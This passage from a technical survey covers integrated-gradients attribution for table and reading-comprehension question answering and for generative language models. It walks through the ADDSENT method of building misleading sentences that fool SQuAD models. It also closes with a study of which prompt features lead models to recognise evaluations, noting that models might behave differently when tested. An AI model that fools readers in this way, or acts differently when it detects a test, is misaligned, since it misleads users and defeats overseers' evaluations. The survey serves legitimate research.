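Mudrakarta and colleagues tested the model on an existing set of altered tables, without retraining it, to measure how often it depended on the order of a table. Accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%. They suggest training on altered tables as a remedy, and note that another model for the same questions gained 7% in accuracy this way.

The model is sometimes right to rely on order. One of the original questions is "What opponent is listed last on the table?", and "last" is the right operation for it. The model errs when it uses position to answer a question about quantity. The earlier Neural Programmer paper describes a related case in which the model was right by luck. For "what team is listed previous to belgium?", it found a correct answer with a program that works only if a single entry matches "belgium".

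### Which results needed attributions

The row-order test and the default programs required no gradients. Anyone who printed the program for the gold-medals question could have seen that "first" was the wrong operation, and reordering the rows would have confirmed it. The stop-word test needed only a list of words. Even the link between column names and default programs might have been found by sorting the tables by program and comparing their headers.

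Attributions were most useful for connecting words to operations. They linked the operation "first" to the word "gold" and to that word's match with a column, and they produced the lists of triggers used for the added phrases. Deleting one word at a time and recording which operations changed could have produced similar lists. For a seven-word question, that takes only seven extra runs, fewer than integrated gradients usually needs. But deletion would not have shown as readily that the word "most" counted against "first", because removing "most" might leave the chosen operation unchanged.

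Mudrakarta and colleagues did not compare the two approaches on tables, so it is unclear whether a ranking based on deletion or word frequency would have found five equally useful items or equally harmful phrases. Their results show that attributions can help find real faults, but not that they are the best way to do so.

### Current systems

Language models have replaced specialized networks such as Neural Programmer. *Table Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 277 papers, describes two main approaches. One is to train a language model further on table questions, often by rewarding correct answers. The other is to have a model break a question into parts and write SQL or Python code to answer them.

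Accuracy on table questions is much higher than in 2018. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 examples from four benchmarks, including WikiTableQuestions. Table-R1-7B, a small model trained for tables, scored 82.3% when it wrote out its reasoning. Zhou and colleagues warn that some of these benchmarks may have leaked into training data. They also report that language models remain more vulnerable to shuffled rows than systems built from separate components, although training with rewards seems to help.

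Wang and colleagues use nearly the same example, "which nation won the most gold medals?" In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, attention concentrated on the "Gold" header and the answer cell, "China". Blocking attention to the table in either the first or second quarter of the layers cut accuracy by 44 to 65 points across five models, so the models clearly needed the table in those layers. But attention on "China" doesn't show how the model found the answer. The pattern could look the same whether the model compared the medal counts or, like Neural Programmer, took the top row of a sorted table.

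Most recent work on "attribution" for tables uses the word differently, to mean identifying the cells that support an answer. *TraceBack* (Anvekar, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of finding these cells, including gradient and attention scores from Qwen3-30B-A3B. On a set of questions about airline reports, using those scores found 97.1% of the cells that people had marked, but only 19.2% of the cells picked this way were correct. The paper's own system, which splits a question into parts and finds evidence for each, reached 95.2% and 52.4% on the same measures. However, it used a different language model, GPT-4o. Agreement with people's markings also does not show which cells a model used.

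Asking a model to cite its evidence is also unreliable, at least for small models. In *ViTaB-A*, Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested four models of about four billion parameters each. When the tables were formatted text, the models answered 55% of the questions correctly on average but identified the supporting cells only 26% of the time, even when given the correct answer. When the tables were in JSON, a common data format, they identified the cells less than 1% of the time.

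In *RSAT*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) trained six small models to cite table cells at every step of their reasoning. A measure of whether the cited cells supported the text rose from 0.22 after basic training to 0.83 after training with rewards. The same automatic judge supplied both the rewards and the final scores, which may have inflated those scores. A model can also cite a cell that supports its answer without having used that cell.

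*Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering* (2024) describes a system whose steps are visible, more like Neural Programmer's. It answers through a series of SQL commands and records which rows and columns each one uses. This record shows exactly how the commands produced the answer, but not which question words led the language model to write them. None of these recent studies scores the question's words. Integrated gradients could do so if applied to the probability of one part of a command, such as MAX, much as Mudrakarta and colleagues applied it to each operation.

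## Questions about a passage of text

In the medal table, "gold" mattered partly because it matched a column name. Such matches are even more common in passages of text, because a question's words often reappear in the sentence that answers it.

Most studies in this area use SQuAD, which has 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Every answer is a span of the paragraph, so a model has to choose where the answer starts and ends. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that BERT takes the question and the passage as one sequence and uses separate output layers to score each position as a possible start and a possible end. A researcher therefore has two scores to explain, and a question word can matter for one but not the other.

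### Adding a misleading sentence

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested whether models could tell a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it. Their main test, ADDSENT, adds a misleading sentence to the end of the passage:

1. Change the question's meaning by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
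2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar and reject any sentence that contradicts the real answer.

This produces up to five sentences per question, and the test uses whichever one leads to the model's worst answer.

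Across 16 models, the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People's scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of that drop came from ordinary mistakes, which are more likely to appear when only the worst of several attempts counts. When one randomly chosen sentence was added, people scored 89.2. In the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% of the new errors were answers taken from the added sentence.

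Training on such misleading sentences raised one model's score on the test from 34.8 to 70.4, but the score was only 39.2 when the sentence came at the start of the passage and contained different fake answers. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence of the passage and reject the usual fake answers.

### Predicting which sentences will work

Mudrakarta and colleagues asked whether attributions could predict when ADDSENT would succeed. They studied a 2018 network by Yu and colleagues, which had an F1 score of 84.6, and computed attributions for the question words using the original passage. They reasoned that the added sentence should fool the model if it changes only question words that the model barely uses, and that the model should ignore the sentence if it lacks a word the model relies on.

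One of their examples is "Who did Kubiak take the place of after Super Bowl XXIV?" The word "Super" had a low score, and the model changed its answer when the passage included "After Champ Bowl XXV, Crowton took the place of Jeff Dean." This fits the idea, but the low score for "Super" can't be the whole explanation, because the sentence also replaced Kubiak with Crowton and XXIV with XXV, and the model overlooked those changes too.

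In "Where according to gross state product does Victoria rank in Australia?", the word "Australia" had a high score. Adding "According to net state product, Adelaide ranks 7 in New Zealand" to the end of the passage did not fool the model, but a version with "Australia" did. That version also came at the start of the passage and used "ranked" instead of "ranks", so it is unclear what changed the answer in this case. Position may not matter much in general, since moving the sentence and changing the fake answers made almost no difference to the model that Jia and Liang had not retrained.

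For the question "Who was Count of Melfi", adding the sentence "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" to the passage had no effect, but the model was fooled when "Bracco" was replaced with "Melfi", a question word with a high attribution score.

Mudrakarta and colleagues then examined 1,000 cases in which the model had originally answered correctly. The added sentence fooled the model in 508 of them. They reported that the sentence failed in 63% of the cases where it lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question, and in 40% of the rest. These percentages and the overall total imply that the groups contained about 400 and 600 cases, respectively.

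| Added sentence | Cases | Fooled the model | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| lacks a high-scoring noun or adjective | about 400 | 37% | 63% |
| all other cases | about 600 | 60% | 40% |

The success rates in the table, 60% and 37%, differ by 23 percentage points, a relative increase of 62%. Mudrakarta and colleagues say that attacks are "50% more likely" to succeed when the sentence includes the question's top-scoring nouns. As a relative increase, this is slightly lower than the table implies, perhaps because they rounded down or counted only nouns.

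The scores are an unreliable predictor. Predicting failure for every case in the first row and success for every case in the second would be right about 61% of the time, compared with 51% for always predicting success.

Some of that advantage may come from the number of shared words instead of the attributions. A sentence that lacks a high-scoring noun lacks at least one question word, so it probably resembles the question less than average. Jia and Liang found that a model was more likely to resist the added sentence when the question was short. Questions of at most eight words made up 32.7% of the cases that one model resisted and only 11.8% of those that fooled it. Jia and Liang explain that changing one word of a short question can make the new sentence irrelevant, while a long question still shares many words with it. Mudrakarta and colleagues don't report a comparison between sentences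 that lack a high-scoring noun and sentences that lack a low-scoring one, which would separate the two explanations.

### Passage words at each layer of BERT

Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*, used integrated gradients to study how BERT gets from the passage to the answer. They trained a 12-layer version on SQuAD and on DuoRC, a collection of questions about film plots, and scored the passage words at each layer:

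1. Take the vectors that enter the layer, and treat the rest of the network as the function to explain.
2. Apply integrated gradients to the passage words' vectors, with a zero baseline and 50 steps.
3. Take the norm of the results for each word.
4. Divide the scores by their total, so that they add up to one.

Ramnath and colleagues then looked at the five highest-scoring passage words at each layer, about half of which were nouns or numbers. They counted how many belonged to the answer, how many were within five words of it, and how many also appeared in the question. They scored only the words in the passage, so their "question words" are passage words that also appear in the question. If the question contains "Broncos" and the passage does not, the word is absent from the results.

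The independent project *MLRC 2020 Towards Interpreting BERT for RCQA* repeated the analysis with 25 steps and 1,000 examples from each collection. It entered a reproducibility challenge, which rejected its report. The table gives the percentages at the first and last layers.

| Data | Study | Also in the question | In the answer | Near the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | original | 22.9 → 12.0 | 27.0 → 34.6 | 9.5 → 13.7 |
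| SQuAD | repeat | 22.5 → 10.4 | 38.1 → 42.9 | 33.0 → 34.0 |
| DuoRC | original | 17.9 → 6.0 | 35.1 → 44.4 | 27.5 → 33.7 |
| DuoRC | repeat | 24.0 → 8.7 | 11.8 → 12.9 | 9.4 → 11.8 |

The fall in the share of question words is the most consistent result, although the share doesn't fall at every layer. In the original SQuAD figures, it dropped to 12.3% at the eighth layer, rose to 18.9% at the ninth and dropped to 10.2% at the tenth. The rise in answer words is less certain, since the repeat study found almost no rise on DuoRC. That may be because the study kept questions whose answers were not in the passage.

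Ramnath and colleagues conclude that the early layers relate the question to the passage and the later ones focus on the answer and the words around it. But in *How Does BERT Answer Questions?* (2019), van Aken, Winter and colleagues trained small classifiers to judge, from the vectors at a given layer, whether a sentence contained the facts needed for the answer. On SQuAD, the classifiers did better at higher layers, which suggests that BERT does much of the relating late. The findings are compatible if BERT detects repeated words early but needs more layers to identify the relevant sentence. However, a classifier's success shows only that the vectors contain the information, not that BERT uses it.

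For questions with "how many" or "how much", Ramnath and colleagues calculated what share of the numbers in the passage were among the five top-scoring words. From the first layer to the last, this share rose from 5.6% to 15.5% on SQuAD and from 12.9% to 22.6% on DuoRC. When the question was how many Super Bowl appearances the Broncos had made, the later layers gave high scores to the correct "eight" but also to "four" and "second". BERT still gave exactly the right answer to 87.35% of the "how many" and "how much" questions on SQuAD, and the researchers found it hard to explain how.

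The answer to such a question is itself a number, so part of the rise in the share of numbers could come from answer words scoring higher at later layers. Rival numbers can also score highly, because BERT has to reject "four" to choose "eight", and a norm is high whether a word supports the answer or counts against it. Signed scores might have shown that "four" lowered the probability of "eight". The score for "four" may also partly reflect other words, whose information has mixed into its vector by the late layers.

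### Why one score per word is not enough

Another example from Mudrakarta and colleagues shows how much a question word's effect depends on the passage. The question was "Where hotel did the Panthers stay at?", and the original passage did not contain the word "hotel". Adding "The Vikings stayed at Chicago hotel" to the passage changed the model's answer. The question's "hotel" presumably had little to match in the original passage, but in the added sentence it matched a word next to a wrong answer.

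Shared wording between the question and the passage can also keep a model from being fooled. Jia and Liang found that four consecutive question words appeared in the original passage in 41.5% of the cases that did not fool one model, but in 21.0% of those that did.

A single score for each word can't express such a match. Suppose that *q* is 1 if "Australia" appears in the question and 0 if it doesn't, and that *p* records the same for the passage. Compare two models:

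*F*₁ = 0.1 + 0.8*qp*

*F*₂ = 0.1 + 0.4*q* + 0.4*p*

The output of *F*₁ rises by 0.8 only when "Australia" appears in both the question and the passage, while the output of *F*₂ rises by 0.4 for each occurrence. If the baseline omits both occurrences, integrated gradients gives each of them 0.4 in both models. Deleting "Australia" from the passage, however, lowers the output to 0.1 in *F*₁ and only to 0.5 in *F*₂. If the baseline kept the passage unchanged, the question word would get 0.8 in *F*₁ and 0.4 in *F*₂, but these scores still wouldn't show which passage word it had to match.

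### Scoring pairs of words

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, proposed a method that scores pairs. It applies integrated gradients to the model's attention weights instead of its word embeddings. If *A*ᵢⱼ is the weight that position *i* gives to position *j*, the attribution of that link is

Attrᵢⱼ = *A*ᵢⱼ × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(α*A*) / ∂*A*ᵢⱼ dα.

The baseline is a model in which no position attends to any other, and α scales the weights from zero to their real values. A link gets a high score if its weight is large and the output is sensitive to that weight as α increases. Hao and colleagues used 20 steps. Adding the scores across all heads (sets of weights) and layers gives one number for each pair of positions. In the example, the link between the two occurrences of "Australia" should score highly in a model like *F*₁ but not in one like *F*₂.

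Tests of the method used BERT models that classify sentences or pairs of sentences. In one pair that BERT labeled a contradiction, the token that separates the sentences had large raw attention weights but small attributions. The highest attributions linked "don't" in one sentence to "I know" in the other. Removing the two attention heads with the highest attributions from every layer sharply reduced accuracy, and did so more than removing heads chosen by their average attention. These results support the method as a measure of which links between words matter, though none of the tasks was question answering.

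Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, applied the method to question answering and saw a problem with scaling every layer's weights at once. The weights in a higher layer normally depend on what happens in the layers below, so forcing them all to change together may distort the gradients. Their layer-wise version scales the weights of only one layer, *l*, and lets the model compute the others as usual:

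Attrᵢⱼ⁽ˡ⁾ = *A*ᵢⱼ⁽ˡ⁾ × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*ₗ(α*A*⁽ˡ⁾) / ∂*A*ᵢⱼ⁽ˡ⁾ dα.

Here *F*ₗ is the output when only layer *l* changes. The calculation is repeated for every layer, and the scores are added up.

Completeness holds within one layer, where the exact scores add up to the change in the output when that layer's attention goes from zero to its real values. The sum over 12 layers combines 12 such changes, so it doesn't correspond to any single change in the answer's probability. The combined scores can rank pairs, but we can't read them as shares of the probability.

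Scores for pairs of words can show which passage words a model matches to a question word, but a score for the question word alone cannot. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, a question asked what government position a woman had held, and the rest of the question specified which woman. The strongest link was between "what government position" and "United States Ambassador" in the passage, which suggested that the model was ignoring the rest of the question. When the researchers added a sentence saying that Hillary Clinton had been secretary of state, the model answered "United States secretary".

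Pairwise attribution still has two problems. It scales down all the attention weights, which normally add up to one for each position, and the resulting model is as artificial as a blend of word embeddings. The vectors in late layers are also mixtures of several words, so a link between two of them isn't always a match between the original words.

### Later scores for the question's own words

A few later studies of BERT and similar models have scored the words of the question, mostly on a small scale. Captum's *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)*, a tutorial for a widely used attribution library, explains one answer from a model trained on SQuAD. The question is "What is important to us?" and the passage is a single sentence about including and supporting "humans of all kinds". "What" and "important" scored highly for the start of the answer. For the end, words in the passage scored higher,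 especially "kinds", the last word of the answer.

This is only one example, and two of its choices affect the scores. The baseline replaces both the question and the passage with padding, so the question and passage words share the credit for any match. The code also takes the highest start score at each step, whichever position has it. If that position changes along the path, the scores explain a mixture of possible answers rather than the model's final answer. A second tutorial, Captum's *Bert SQUAD Interpret2*, computes importance scores for the attention weights and finds them more meaningful than the weights alone.

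Two student reports are similarly limited. Arkhangelskaia and Dutta (2019), in *Whatcha lookin' at?*, used DeepLIFT on the question "when did beyonce start becoming popular?" The score for "beyonce" disappeared at the fifth layer and returned in the last ones, which they interpret as the model checking its answer against the question. One example is too little evidence for that interpretation. San Joaquin and Skubacz (2022), in *Applying Multilingual Models to Question Answering (QA)*, applied integrated gradients to a model that judges whether a passage contains the answer. In the five answerable examples they examined, full stops and commas were often among the highest-scoring tokens. Replacing these marks made the model less confident in many of its correct judgments, but the researchers did not replace low-scoring tokens for comparison.

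*How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* examines the whole SQuAD validation set with a different method. It trains a small network to hide as many tokens as possible without changing the answer of a 24-layer BERT model. The small network takes as input the vectors that BERT has computed up to a given layer. Hiding question tokens generally required vectors from higher layers than hiding passage tokens did, which suggests that each question token mattered more on average. BERT kept its original answer more than 90% of the time, even with more than 95% of all tokens hidden.

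The same work shows why searching for the smallest sufficient input can be misleading here. When BERT received only the words "Stanford University", it returned them as the answer because there was nothing else to choose. The search therefore discarded the whole question, even though BERT may have used the question when it had the full passage.

Ye and colleagues ran the closest successor to the 1,000-case test, using 276 questions with several ADDSENT sentences each. Their RoBERTa model scored 92.2 on ordinary SQuAD questions and 68.0 on the altered ones. They added up the attributions of the proper nouns and numbers in each question and predicted that the model would resist every misleading sentence if the total was high. Pairwise scores predicted this better than integrated gradients did. But the total doesn't depend on which words from the question the misleading sentence kept. If "Australia"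 has a high score, the prediction is the same for a sentence about New Zealand as for one about Australia, even though Mudrakarta and colleagues' results suggest that the sentence about Australia is more likely to fool the model.

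## Applying the method to language models that write their answers

BERT answers a SQuAD question by choosing a start and an end in the passage, which leaves two scores to explain. A chatbot might answer the question about Sweden's medals by writing "Sweden won 12 medals after the war." It writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If the prompt is *x* and the answer consists of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T, the probability of the whole answer is

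*p*(*y*₁, …, *y*_T | *x*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × *p*(*y*_T | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*_{T−1}).

When a language model writes its answer one word at a time, a word such as "won" is an output at one step and an input at the next. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that attributions for such a model have no fixed meaning until the researcher specifies five things: the number to explain, the part of the output it belongs to, what stays constant, how the model generates text, and which inputs can receive a score.

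### Choosing the target

A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits to probabilities. If *z*_v is the logit of token *v*, the probability of token *y* is exp(*z*_y) divided by the sum of exp(*z*_v) over the vocabulary. The target can be a token's logit, its probability, its log probability, or the difference between two tokens' logits.

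Suppose that the only possible next tokens are "12", "9" and "yes", and that all three logits are 0 for an empty question. The word "many" adds 2 to the logits of both "12" and "9", and "Sweden" adds 1 to the logit of "12" alone. Integrated gradients then gives these scores:

| Target | "many" | "Sweden" |
|---|---|---|
| logit of "12" | 2 | 1 |
| probability of "12" | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| log-probability of "12" | 0.29 | 0.46 |
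| logit of "12" minus logit of "9" | 0 | 1 |

"Many" scores highest for the logit of "12" because it raises that logit the most. It also raises the logit of "9", so it has less effect on the probability of "12", which depends on both logits. It scores zero in the last row because it does not favor either number over the other.

Using the logit, the log-probability or the probability as the output to explain also changes the token rankings in a real model. Nguyen applied integrated gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, an openly available language model, on 120 questions from the Natural Questions collection, with answers of up to 16 tokens. The correlation between the rankings of the prompt's tokens was only 0.57 for the logit and the log-probability, and 0.47 for the log-probability and the probability.

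To explain a whole answer, a researcher can use its log-probability, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Integrated gradients is linear, so a question word's score for the answer is the sum of its scores for the separate tokens. This sum can be misleading when the answer repeats words from the question. For example, "after" might score highly because it helps the model write "after the war", even if it had no effect on the number in the answer, "12". Using only the log-probability of "12" avoids this problem.

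### Instructions, formatting and the model's own words

In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" into French as "Le chien est noir." After the model has written "Le chien est", those words help it predict "noir" because an adjective is likely to come next. But the meaning of "noir" comes from "black" in the prompt. If every earlier token can receive a score, "Le chien est" may receive most of the attribution.

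Across the 120 questions, an average of 29% of the total absolute attribution went to the model's own earlier tokens, 25% to the question, and 10% to the system prompt, which contains standing instructions. The other 36% went to chat-formatting tokens, much of it to the marker that opens the text.

Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding that the prompt hardly mattered because the model's own earlier words got the highest scores. Suppose a model includes a false statement in a summary, and the words just before it score highest. The source document may still have led to the error by influencing those words.

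Nguyen removed the model's own words from the calculation by setting their baseline values equal to their real embeddings, so they stayed the same along the whole path and received zero attribution. This also changed the ranking of the prompt's tokens. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the earlier one, and the two top-five lists shared 56% of their tokens on average.

This second calculation still blanked the instructions and formatting along with the question. To score only the question's words, as Mudrakarta and colleagues did, a researcher would also have to keep the instructions, formatting and context at their real values.

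### Models that switch between experts

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, a common design for large language models. Its layers contain many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. As the embeddings move from the baseline to the real prompt, the router may switch experts, which makes the output jump. A jump has no gradient, so integrated gradients leaves it out. If the target rises smoothly from 0.1 to 0.4, jumps to 0.6 and then rises smoothly to 0.9, the scores add up to 0.6 instead of the full change of 0.8, however many steps the calculation uses.

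Nguyen measured how far the scores' total was from its correct value on 60 of the questions. The median error was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen fixed the experts to those the router chose for the real prompt, the error was 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. But the scores then no longer include a word's effect on the choice of experts.

Errors this large may explain some of the disagreement between targets. The rankings still contained some information, since removing tokens in order of their scores worked better than removing them in random order for 91% of the answer tokens, although random order is a weak baseline.

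### Tracing influence through written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. One question in the MorehopQA dataset asks how many letters come between the first and last letters of a film director's first name. A model might find the name "Martha" in the prompt, write it down, and then count the four letters in the middle. When it then writes "4", the "Martha" it wrote may influence that answer more than anything in the prompt.

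Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, describe a method called CAGE that follows influence through such intermediate text:

1. Use an attribution method, such as integrated gradients, to score all the text before each generated token.
2. Average the scores by sentence.
3. Set negative scores to zero, and scale the rest so that the weights leading to each generated sentence add up to one.
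4. Multiply the weights along every route from the prompt to the answer, and add up the routes.

Suppose the answer has a weight of 0.2 on the question and 0.8 on a sentence of reasoning, and that sentence has weights of 0.5 on the question and 0.5 on a table. The question's total influence is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the table's is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Counting only direct links from the prompt would give the table nothing. In general, if the matrix *A* contains the direct weights, the total influence is

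*A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = *A*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹,

where *I* is the identity matrix and each power of *A* adds routes that are one link longer.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on math word problems to which they had added irrelevant sentences. Their coverage score is the share of the relevant sentences that received roughly an equal part of the attribution, between 0.5 and 1.5 times an even split. These are the results with integrated gradients as the underlying method, using 20 steps and a baseline of end-of-sequence tokens:

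| Model | Direct links only | CAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 0.551 | 0.635 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.160 | 0.151 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.382 | 0.414 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.582 | 0.580 |

The gains were much larger for methods that replace whole sentences and measure the effect. One such method's score rose from 0.237 to 0.420 on Llama 3 3B. The 40% average improvement that Walker and Ewetz report across all methods is therefore a poor guide to how much CAGE improves integrated gradients. The coverage score also assumes that a model relies about equally on every relevant sentence, which may not be true.

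A second test removed the prompt's sentences in order of their scores and tracked the probability of the original output, which should fall quickly if the scores are good. CAGE improved on direct links in all 24 comparisons that used integrated gradients. For Llama 3 8B on MorehopQA, it reduced the area under the probability curve from 0.474 to 0.412 (lower is better). Scoring sentences by replacing them one at a time gave 0.341 even without CAGE, but the test favors this method because both replace sentences in the same way.

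CAGE discards negative scores because they made the totals unstable when multiplied along many routes. A sentence that counted against the answer therefore looks the same as one that had no effect. CAGE also passes on credit for a whole sentence of reasoning, even if the answer depends on only one number in it. The tests scored sentences, so they don't show whether the method can identify which question words mattered.

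### The case against plain integrated gradients

In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) argue that following a path from a zero baseline makes attributions worse in language models. They prefer only the gradient at the real input, and score each token by the length of its gradient vector.

Their main example is a prompt describing a person, which LLaMA-3.2 1B, a small language model, might complete with "liberal". The gradient of the "liberal" logit at the real input highlighted "Columbia", but integrated gradients assigned so much credit to the first few tokens that "Columbia" no longer stood out.

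To find out why, Liu and colleagues looked at the gradients at different points on the path. About 1% of the way from the baseline, the gradients were large and concentrated on the first tokens, and they decreased roughly exponentially with position. At intermediate points, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern near the baseline to language models' tendency to attend heavily to the first tokens, whatever they are.

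They don't explain why the gradients there are so large. One likely reason is that language models rescale each token's vector inside every layer. If a layer divides a vector by its length, a small change has about 100 times its usual effect when the vector has 1% of its normal length.

This diagnosis comes from one sentence and one small model. Liu and colleagues also scored each token by the length of its attribution vector. If they had summed the signed entries instead, large positive and negative values for the first tokens might have partly canceled.

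Liu and colleagues ran broader benchmarks, with six models of one to four billion parameters and 1,000 passages for each of two tasks. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a story passage, and in the other task it predicts the last word of an English translation from German. They removed the 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with the highest scores and measured the change in the correct word's log-probability. Integrated gradients, with 20 steps, did best in only one of the 12 combinations of model and task.

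We can isolate the effect of the path by comparing integrated gradients with input × gradient, which multiplies the embedding by the gradient at the real input. Liu and colleagues ran the test twice, replacing the removed tokens first with zero vectors and then with padding. In the LAMBADA results below, more negative numbers are better.

| Model | Zeros: integrated gradients | Zeros: input × gradient | Padding: integrated gradients | Padding: input × gradient |
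|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.36 | −1.61 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | −0.69 | −1.12 | −0.77 | −1.32 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −1.71 | −1.72 | −2.06 | −2.06 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.80 | −1.81 |
| Gemma-3 1B | −0.69 | −1.56 | −0.81 | −0.80 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −1.50 | −1.70 | −0.51 | −0.51 |

The path hurt the results for the LLaMA models and made almost no difference for the Qwen models. For the Gemma models, it hurt only when zeros replaced the removed tokens. Integrated gradients did best in only one combination of task and model, translation with Gemma-3 4B, and that result also depended on using zeros. The evidence against the path is strong for LLaMA but doesn't extend to every language model. Neither task is question answering, and the tests ranked all the tokens in the text together instead of holding a context fixed.

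Liu and colleagues also object that integrated gradients takes about 20 times as much computation as a single gradient. The factor is about 20 because they used 20 steps, and with 500 steps it would be about 500.

### Evidence in favor

Nguyen and colleagues (a different Nguyen) reached a more favorable conclusion with GRAINS, the steering method they also used on image models. For text, GRAINS finds the three tokens that most favor a good answer over a bad one, and the three that most favor the bad answer. It blanks each set in turn, measures how the model's internal vectors change over 50 examples, and uses those changes to compute the adjustment that steers the model.

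The researchers tried four ways of choosing the tokens for Llama-3.1-8B. One was SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many slightly altered copies of the input. The table shows the model's accuracy on multiple-choice tests of truthfulness (TruthfulQA), toxicity (Toxigen) and faithfulness to a given context (FaithEval).

| Test | No steering | Random tokens | Gradient at the input | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
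|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 34.15% | 38.47% | 41.68% | 45.06% | 47.37% |
| Toxigen | 48.10% | 52.66% | 55.28% | 58.32% | 60.94% |
| FaithEval | 68.00% | 67.29% | 69.12% | 71.13% | 70.94% |
| Average | 50.08% | 52.81% | 55.36% | 58.17% | 59.75% |

Integrated gradients had the best average, but it led SmoothGrad by only 1.6 points, and SmoothGrad did slightly better on FaithEval. These figures measure how useful the chosen tokens were for steering, so they are only indirect evidence that the model relied on those tokens. A more direct test was to blank tokens. Blanking those with the most negative scores made the model favor the good answer more, and blanking those with the most positive scores made it favor that answer less. Nguyen and colleagues did not run this test on the other methods.

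Both studies can be right because they calculated different things. Liu and colleagues explained a single logit and took the length of each attribution vector. Nguyen and colleagues explained the difference between two answers' log-probabilities and summed each vector's entries, keeping their signs. If the first token raises the logits of both answers equally, its effect cancels in the difference. But the choice of target probably accounts for only part of the disagreement. GRAINS still reached 45.29% on TruthfulQA with the log-probability of one answer as the target, compared with 47.37% with the difference.

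The number of steps may also matter. GRAINS used five for text. If these were evenly spaced and ended at the real input, the first was 20% of the way along the path, well past the region near the baseline where Liu and colleagues found the largest gradients. Skipping that region could make the scores more useful for choosing tokens. Running the same model with both targets, both ways of combining entries and several step counts would show which difference matters most.

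### Models that learn from missing words

Another response to the problem is to include blank inputs in a model's training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model. Training replaces a random share of each text's tokens, from none to all of them, with a mask token, and the model learns to restore the originals. Madsen and colleagues argue that a mask is a meaningful way to represent an absent word because the model was trained on texts with any combination of words missing.

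This is a good argument for using masks as the baseline, but it only partly supports integrated gradients. The model has learned to handle masks, but not embeddings halfway between a mask and "Sweden". Madsen and colleagues use a simpler definition of a token's attribution that requires no path: the drop in the answer's logit when a mask replaces the token. They also criticize gradient methods, including integrated gradients, for measuring the effect of tiny changes when people want to know the effect of removing a word. That objection applies better to a single gradient, because integrated gradients accounts for the full change in the output from the baseline to the input. However, its score for one word still doesn't predict the effect of deleting that word.

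*The Attribution Contract*, whose author also worked on Steerling-8B, measures how closely integrated gradients satisfies completeness on that model. For the version trained to follow instructions, the error in the total fell from 27% with 128 steps to 13% with 2,048. This is encouraging because more steps did not reliably help on OLMoE, though the two models also differ in size, design and training data. The baseline was the zero vector, so the result doesn't show whether the model's learned mask would work better.

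### Finding what makes a prompt look like a test

Researchers have also used integrated gradients to study prompts in general. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) studied which features of a prompt lead a model to classify it as a test instead of a real request. This matters because a model might behave differently when it recognizes a test.

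They studied two models, Phi-3 Mini and the larger Phi-3 Medium, with 300 prompts that another language model had written. In one pair, the realistic version came from someone adding an exercise to a statistics tutoring app, and the test version asked for the same probability as a multiple-choice question. The procedure was as follows:

1. Place each prompt inside instructions to answer with one word, "Evaluation" or "Deployment".
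2. Take the logit of "Evaluation" minus the logit of "Deployment" as the target.
3. Compute integrated gradients with a zero baseline and 50 steps, and add up the entries for each token with their signs.
4. Discard the scores for the surrounding instructions.
5. Combine each token's scores across all the prompts, leaving out tokens that appeared fewer than three times.

A positive score means a token pushed the model towards "Evaluation". The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total signal in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in Phi-3 Medium. Markers of multiple-choice options were prominent among Phi-3 Mini's top tokens. Singh and Chaudhary conclude that the smaller model relies on a few features of the format, while the larger one uses more of the context.

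The difference in concentration fits this conclusion but doesn't establish it. A few tokens can dominate the total because of their format, their meaning, or the distortion near the zero baseline that Liu and colleagues describe. The comparison also involves only two models. Discarding the instructions' scores is different from holding the instructions fixed. If the instructions were blank at the baseline too, their scores include part of their joint effect with the prompt, so the remaining scores don't measure what the prompt added.

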